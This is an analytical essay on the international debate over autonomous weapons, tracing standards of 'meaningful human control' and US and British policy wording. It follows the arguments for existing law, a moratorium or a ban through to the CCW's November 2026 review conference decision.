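Two examples show the differences. In the first, a captain who expects a missile attack checks that no friendly aircraft are near, then switches a Phalanx gun to automatic for 20 minutes while the crew watch it. In the second, an officer launches a munition that has no radio link and searches a wide area for enemy radars for six hours.

| Standard | Ship's gun | Searching munition |
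|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control over individual attacks" | Passes, if the incoming missiles count as one attack | Fails, because nobody knows where it will strike or what will be nearby |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Passes | Can pass, if six hours matches the commander's intention and senior officials approve the weapon |
| "Always be under human control" | Passes | Unclear; passes if setting the target type and area counts as control |

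The American verdicts are fairly well supported. The 2018 paper cites Phalanx as a case where less human involvement may be more appropriate, and mentions detecting enemy radar signals as a sensible use of autonomy. The British verdict is a guess at what ministers meant. The 2011 doctrine suggests they would have been lenient, since it cites Brimstone and the anti-radar missile ALARM as evidence that some autonomous operation was "probably achievable now" where targets are easy to distinguish.

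Whether a weapon meets Article 36's standard depends on how people use it. A munition could pass if an officer had just observed an air-defence site and confined the munition to within two kilometres of it for ten minutes, but a gun that a captain left on automatic for a month in a busy strait should fail. The standard would therefore restrict the use of many weapons and prohibit only those that nobody could use within such limits.

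### Common ground in May 2014

In *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014*, delivered for Article 36 at the opening of the May meeting, Boillot (2014) asked governments to make meaningful human control an explicit legal requirement and to explain how they controlled the weapons they already had. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* reports that Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland made strong statements in favour of human control over individual attacks. The chair reported that many speakers said the notion "could be useful to address the question of autonomy", while others wanted further study.

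The agreement was wide partly because it committed states to little. According to Wareham, Britain said it was committed to meaningful human control over all weapons but saw no need for a new treaty. Germany supported the idea but asked what it meant. Summing up the technical session, the German ambassador said there was a widespread understanding that humans should keep some sort of control, but no clear definition of "what this control should look like". Participants in the ICRC's March meeting had also agreed on the principle without clearly defining it.

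India called human control a "vague concept" that needed more discussion. The United States said the phrase did not capture the full range of human activity in developing and using a weapon. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), the United States also shared the concern that the term was subjective and hard to understand. Pakistan, which wanted a ban, said the "vague" notion was not an adequate alternative to prohibition and asked for "clear and common rules with no uncertainty".

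Christof Heyns told the Arms Control Association after the meeting that the concept would have to be developed further. Article 36 noted in its *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014) that by November states were talking about meaningful, adequate or sufficient control, and sometimes about judgement instead.

### Vagueness, old weapons and ideal conditions

Article 36 responded to criticism that "meaningful" was vague by arguing that any other adjective would be just as vague until governments agreed on what it required. This is a fair answer to the United States, whose own standard is no more precise, but a poor one to Pakistan, which worried that governments would adopt the phrase and never define it. Article 36 preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate" because "appropriate" suggests that the control required changes with the context.

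Matthew Waxman objected in May that the standard could call many existing weapons into doubt. He was right, if the standard is to mean anything. Anti-personnel mines would fail it, and so would Harpy in its usual role. A sensor-fused weapon is doubtful too, because a school bus might match its target profile. It remains doubtful at least until its makers publish what else it might hit, which they had not done by 2014.

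Whether this counts against the standard depends on how good the existing practice is. Armies have sometimes imposed similar limits on themselves. In Afghanistan, the rules of engagement required a human to monitor a Brimstone missile's attack until impact, according to Peace Research Institute Oslo research that Article 36 cites. The missile's ability to choose its own targets was "ill-suited" to that war, and Britain added a way for people to oversee the final selection. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, cites Paul Scharre's observation that few countries have deployed weapons like Harpy, although the technology is fairly accessible. That may show reluctance to give up control, or it may only show that few armies needed such a weapon.

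Scharre objected in May that meaningful human control assumed an idealised world, and he developed the objection with Michael Horowitz in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They mainly criticised ICRAC, the academics' group, which had told the May meeting that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, enough time to deliberate about the target, and a way to suspend the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre answered that people have fought without perfect knowledge of the target area at least since the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Armies have almost never met ICRAC's standard, so it can't be used to identify what is new about autonomy.

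Horowitz and Scharre are right about ICRAC's wording, under which even the ship's gun would fail. The rock is a weaker example, because little can change in the few seconds it is in the air, whereas a munition may search for hours. The longer a weapon operates, the more a commander needs a way to stop it. The objection also does little to weaken Article 36's position, because Article 36 had asked for "adequate" information, the word Horowitz and Scharre say they prefer.

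### UNIDIR's defence of an undefined phrase

UNIDIR did not think "meaningful human control" needed a precise definition yet. Its paper presents the idea as a way to discuss autonomous weapons, "not a solution" to the problems they raise. Diplomats without technical training can follow a discussion about control. Such a discussion also concerns every country, unlike one about advanced robotics, which concerns only the few that can build them. And it doesn't require anyone to predict what software will be able to do in 20 years.

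The paper adds that the law of war already contains terms that treaties leave undefined, such as "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects". That comparison is only partly reassuring. Additional Protocol I does define indiscriminate attacks, which include those not directed at a specific military objective. Lawyers can apply such terms because states have spent decades attaching rules and examples to them, and states had not yet done this for meaningful human control.

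UNIDIR also noticed that the phrase was changing as it spread. People were dropping "over individual attacks", and some now meant control over the weapon or over its critical functions. A navy could have complete control over a weapon in the sense that the weapon always returns when recalled, but no control over whom it attacks before then. The institute wanted speakers to state what the human was supposed to control.

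It also examined possible limits on when and where a weapon may operate. The Hague Convention of 1907 set a precedent for time limits by requiring unanchored sea mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. But a modern army might reactivate a weapon at the end of each permitted period, and outsiders would struggle to verify that a machine beyond radio range had stopped. Limits on place have a similar weakness, because armies have always taken weapons designed for one setting into another.

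UNIDIR considered two alternatives to meaningful human control as a standard. One was to ask only whether a weapon would predictably comply with the law. Engineers can measure that, at least in theory, but it assumes that existing law covers every ethical concern. The other was to require that a human intend each death. That fits many people's sense of what is wrong with killing by machine, but it leaves open whether the intention must be the commander's or could be a programmer's. The institute thought discussions of human control could include both ideas.

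### The refinements of 2015 and 2016

Horowitz and Scharre looked at how people control weapons in practice, from soldiers storming a building to pilots firing at aircraft they can't see. They concluded that control requires informed, conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that the action is lawful, and a weapon whose design, testing and operator training let people control it effectively. They also described two views of meaningful human control, without choosing between them. Some people treated it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that armies can obey existing law. Others thought it was a further legal requirement, so that a weapon could satisfy every other rule and still be illegal.

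Article 36 revised its own list for the CCW's meeting in April 2016. It added requirements for the technology, which must behave predictably, seldom fail, and be something its users can understand. It also said that a weapon which operates for a long time may need some means for people to intervene, since both the commander's information and the commander's purpose go out of date. The four versions compare as follows:

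| | Article 36, 2013 | ICRAC, 2014 | Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Article 36, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Adequate | Full | Enough to ensure the action is lawful | Accurate, covering the aim, the weapon and the setting |
| Human act | Start the attack | Deliberate, with enough time | Make an informed, conscious decision | Judge and act in good time |
| Ability to stop the weapon | Not listed | Always | Not required | May be necessary if it operates for long |
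| Weapon and training | Not listed | Not listed | Tested weapon, trained operators | Predictable, reliable and understandable weapon |
| Accountability | Required | Not listed | Follows from the rest | Required, including for those who make and maintain the weapon |

The two sides had moved closer. CNAS (2016), the think tank where Horowitz and Scharre worked, told the same meeting that humans must be able to determine when a weapon is no longer appropriate and its attacks should stop. It wanted limits on autonomy so that a failure could not become a catastrophe, but it was not calling for real-time supervision, which many existing weapons lack.

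Heather Roff, who worked on the concept with Richard Moyes of Article 36, argued in December 2016 that meaningful human control and the American standard were essentially the same. She returned to this argument in 2024 in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*. Both standards place the legal duties on people, not weapons, and in her view neither has ever required anyone to pull a trigger or physically control a weapon in flight.

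Roff is right that much of the quarrel over "control" and "judgment" is about words. But as long as Article 36 insists on a judgement about each attack, the two standards are not equivalent, because the searching munition fails the "control" standard and can pass the "judgment" one. Her essay partly explains why the matter stayed unsettled. She reports that Moyes privately called the phrase a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table. The paper they wrote together, which *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control* excerpts, describes it as a point of "coalescence" whose details people had left open to encourage agreement. Eight years later, she did not think the debate had produced much clarity.

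### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

Governments have since moved towards wording that nearly all of them can accept. The guiding principles that CCW states endorsed in 2019 refer to human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, without using the word "control" in that sentence. In their 2023 report, the treaty's governmental experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. These are largely the limits on space and time that Article 36 had proposed ten years earlier, but they include no numbers and apply only "when necessary".

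In 2022, Britain settled the ambiguity in its pledge. Its defence ministry's policy on artificial intelligence calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which it says can mean either supervising the weapon in real time or setting its parameters. The munition that searches for six hours can meet this standard. The new wording is more honest than "always under human control", but many people who heard the pledge in 2013 probably thought it promised more.

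When the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, it kept the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and added that weapons using artificial intelligence must follow the department's ethical principles for AI. Machine vision had improved greatly since the 2012 version. The drafters wanted a flexible term that could outlast such changes, but that flexibility also allows an army to delegate far more to machines than it could in 2012 without violating the directive's wording.

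In May 2025 the chair of the CCW talks circulated a draft text that used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combining the United States' preferred term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". The draft omitted the word "meaningful" and no longer insisted on control over individual attacks. An officer who wanted to send a munition to search for radars for six hours would still have to ask how much judgement and control was appropriate in that context, and two governments could give opposite answers.

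## The choice between existing law, a moratorium and a ban

A government can put a standard of human control into its own policy or into a treaty, but it can't change a treaty whenever it likes. In 2014 few governments had decided whether they wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. Some participants in the debates wanted one that banned the weapons in advance. Others preferred to rely on existing law, and others wanted a moratorium until states had agreed on rules.

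### The options in 2014

Britain and Matthew Waxman thought existing law was adequate, and the United States also opposed a ban. Supporters of relying on existing law wanted more states to carry out legal reviews of new weapons and to be more open about how they conducted them. Because few states had formal review procedures, this could have changed what armies did without creating a new prohibition.

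The weakness of relying on existing law is that each state judges its own weapons, usually in secret. If a government approved a munition that searches for radars over a city, its neighbours might not find out until it had been used. They would learn little about whether the weapon worked if the government published only its review procedure. Test results would be more informative, but publishing them would also help an enemy deceive the weapon.

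A moratorium would have gone further than existing law. In 2013 Christof Heyns had asked states to stop testing, producing, transferring and using the weapons until they had agreed on an international framework. Ronald Arkin supported a pause on deployment only. He wanted proof that the machines obey the law better than soldiers, which nobody could obtain under Heyns's moratorium because it would have stopped testing. But armies that may build and test the weapons during a pause will end up with stockpiles, trained crews and a strong interest in ending the pause.

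Someone also has to decide when a moratorium ends. If it lasts until every state agrees on a framework, a single government can prolong it indefinitely by refusing to agree. If it ends on a fixed date, a government that wants the weapons can simply wait until then.

Mary Wareham counted five states that called for a ban in May 2014: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. Human Rights Watch and the rest of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also wanted one. Pakistan feared an arms race, while the Holy See argued that decisions over life and death require human qualities such as compassion. None of the five was a leading developer of autonomous weapons, so a treaty among them alone would have stopped few of these weapons. Campaigners hoped that an early ban would also attract the leading developers, because an army loses less by giving up a weapon before it has bought it and built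 its war plans around it.

Opponents worried that a ban would lead to more civilian deaths if autonomous weapons turned out to be better than soldiers at avoiding them. The dispute over definitions also made it unclear whether a ban would affect no weapon in service or outlaw even the guns that protect warships from missiles.

### The ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners' favourite precedent was the CCW's fourth protocol, which states adopted in October 1995. It bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. It also bans transferring such weapons, but not developing or making them. It doesn't cover lasers that blind people as a side effect of other military uses, such as disabling an enemy's optical equipment, though armies must take feasible precautions to avoid this.

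In 1995, blinding lasers were closer to deployment than the autonomous weapons that campaigners feared in 2014. A Chinese company was offering one for sale, and the US Army had a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people and was almost ready for production until the Pentagon cancelled it that October. The diplomats therefore knew quite precisely what they were banning. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*, from the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), reports that the protocol had 111 parties by May 2026.

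One objection to the analogy is that a blinding laser is a device with one effect, while autonomy is a function that engineers can add to drones, missiles, ships or guns. An army with 1,000 remotely piloted drones that carry cameras and onboard computers could turn them all into autonomous weapons with a software update, but it could not convert rifles into blinding lasers that way.

Lasers are a general technology too, so the objection is weaker than it looks. Armies use them to measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol allows those uses. States could similarly forbid weapons specifically designed to select and attack people without human intervention, while still allowing navigation software. Such a rule would be no harder to write than the one on lasers, though it would be harder to enforce.

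The analogy has more serious problems with evidence and military value. Permanent blindness is a distinctive injury, so doctors can diagnose it and count the victims, but an autonomous drone leaves the same wounds as a piloted one. Armies also lost little by giving up blinding lasers, since they had many other ways to put a soldier out of action, whereas in Ukraine autonomous guidance may determine whether a drone hits anything. The protocol is good evidence that CCW states can ban a weapon early, but not that they can ban one that the most powerful of them badly want.

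### Formal talks and votes in New York

Government experts met informally twice more, in 2015 and 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In December 2016 the CCW's Fifth Review Conference created the formal Group of Governmental Experts that campaigners had wanted in 2014. It gave the group ten days of meetings in 2017, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017).

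Stop Killer Robots' *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* reports that China told the same conference for the first time that it saw a need for a new international instrument. The ban China proposed in 2018 was narrow, covering the use but not the development of fully autonomous weapons. China defined these as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop after activation and that learn in ways exceeding human expectations.

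Human Rights Watch (2021) found that by 2021 most CCW states were calling for a legally binding instrument, while a minority thought existing law was enough. The minority prevailed at the Sixth Review Conference that December. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reports that states could agree only on ten more days of discussion in 2022. Human Rights Watch (2022) concluded that the CCW was unlikely to produce a treaty, partly because of its consensus rule and lack of deadlines.

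The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so supporters of a treaty also took the issue there. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge CCW states to move to negotiations. This time the United States voted against, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, and China abstained, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. The resolutions put pressure on governments but are not legally binding.

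### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Over these years many supporters of a treaty stopped asking for a single ban and adopted a two-part approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Supporters of this approach disagree about which weapons to prohibit.

Human Rights Watch and the ICRC both want to prohibit weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch would also prohibit weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and regulate the rest so that humans keep control of them, while the ICRC would also prohibit weapons that behave unpredictably. The CCW talks have considered a weaker ban, which the Reuters reporter Le Poidevin described in March 2026 as covering only weapons that can't comply with existing international humanitarian law.

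The weaker version would change little, because using a weapon that can't comply with the law is already illegal. It could still help if states had to agree on which weapons those are. A ban on targeting people would have more effect. DODAAM's sentry gun could no longer fire at people by itself, even if it recognised them perfectly. Phalanx and Harpy could stay in service, under limits on where and for how long they operate. Phalanx can kill an aircraft's pilot and Harpy can kill a radar's crew, so the ban would have to cover only weapons that identify people as targets. An army could then legally send out a munition that searches for troop carriers, even though it would kill the soldiers inside.

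This approach answers Waxman's objection that strict standards would rule out existing defensive systems. It also deals with both strategic and tactical decisions. Limiting the types of target restricts what a machine may attack at all, while limiting time and area mainly keeps the commander's judgement up to date.

The expert group's latest text contains most of the regulation and none of the new prohibitions. In 2023 the parties gave the group its first three-year mandate. They asked for the elements of an instrument, preferably by the end of 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate from the group's draft. A year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The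 group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting.

The report's definition resembles the ICRC's from 2014, but excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack decide the specific target and the timing. Its measures include the limits on targets, time and place that the group had agreed on in 2023, a way to deactivate a weapon where feasible, and safeguards against biased data and automation bias. The report also keeps the principle that humans remain responsible.

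Nihon Jiji Shimbun summarises a paper in which the ICRC objected that the group had confirmed general principles without agreeing on any substantive prohibitions or restrictions. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was dropped from the final text. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* reports that campaigners similarly complained about the failure to deal with weapons designed to strike people. They said the United States, Russia and their allies had weakened the text during the last week.

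### What states wanted from the Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's 128 parties had to decide what to do with this text at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. The main proposals, and the decision that the parties eventually took, were as follows:

| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Time for meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
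| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states seeking a treaty | A new protocol | Draft by the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference documents | A new protocol | Draft by the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

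The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Løvold (2026) writes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that their proposal named no particular prohibitions but would have built on the experts' September text. The states thought negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements while drafting, because more discussion would only repeat old arguments.

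The United States argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Non-binding rules can take effect sooner than a treaty, but the American timetable would have lost most of that advantage. The first version could have come two years after the seven states' target date for a complete draft treaty, and the final report would have gone to the next review conference in 2031.

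Russia opposed any formal negotiations. According to Jurist, it maintained that existing law governed the weapons and that the talks had to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations.

EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France and Germany took positions in between. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

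Supporters of binding rules were in the majority. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. According to Jurist, that count includes states that were only open to negotiating an instrument. Løvold counts 130 countries that have signalled support for a treaty, some of which must be outside the CCW.

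### How the mandate changed

On the first day, Russia objected to the agenda. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and continued informally in closed meetings. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union.

A clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates weakened the plan. Løvold favours a treaty but quotes the successive drafts. By Thursday evening the text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon it referred to a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. During the night this became an ordinary protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts.

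At about two in the morning the draft no longer included a commitment to a treaty, but under it the experts would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the states seeking a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced the agreement at 4.30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

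Under the adopted decision, the group of experts must "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. Nihon Jiji Shimbun, working from the text the UN's disarmament office published as adopted, reports that the instrument must set out the principles and requirements of international humanitarian law that apply to the weapons, and how states should implement them. The group must also consider whether states need to codify or develop that law.

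The group will meet for ten days a year in 2027 and 2028, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the 2028 annual meeting. Its report must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The decision doesn't order the group to write a legally binding instrument, but it explicitly leaves the possibility open. Politico's account, which Stanciuc relays, is therefore too strong in saying that the decision doesn't mention one.

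### Progress or collapse

In a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the Swiss foreign ministry called the result "a significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", and Løvold wrote that states would now have to pursue legal rules elsewhere.

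The series of mandates gives the Swiss some support. In 2021 the experts had to work on "possible measures", and in 2023 on "a set of elements of an instrument". Now they have to write the instrument itself, with a shorter deadline than before. But the new mandate, like the earlier ones, does not settle the instrument's legal force, so states made no progress on the question that most divided the conference. The new mandate also lacks the earlier reference to prohibitions, so a text that only explains how existing law applies could satisfy it in full. Britain and Waxman would have had little reason to object to such a text in 2014.

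A single government can still stop a treaty at several points. The experts need consensus on the text and on their recommendation about its form, and the parties then need consensus to adopt a protocol. Russia or the United States could accept the whole text but refuse to make it binding.

A protocol binds only the states that join it, but those that stay outside still have reason to care, because a treaty can make a weapon harder to sell and harder for allies to use. Nihon Jiji Shimbun warns of a different danger, that Japan would have to obey a protocol while Russia, China and North Korea did not. This objection is serious for a country that needs the weapons to defend itself, but weaker for Japan, whose government said in 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons without any human involvement.

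States that want binding rules sooner could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after CCW talks failed to ban either weapon. Such a treaty could include the ban on targeting people that the experts left out, and could borrow the definition and limits that all CCW states have already accepted. The United States, Russia and China would probably stay out, as they did from both earlier treaties. Some members might also leave. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia, and they could face the same pressure over autonomous drones.
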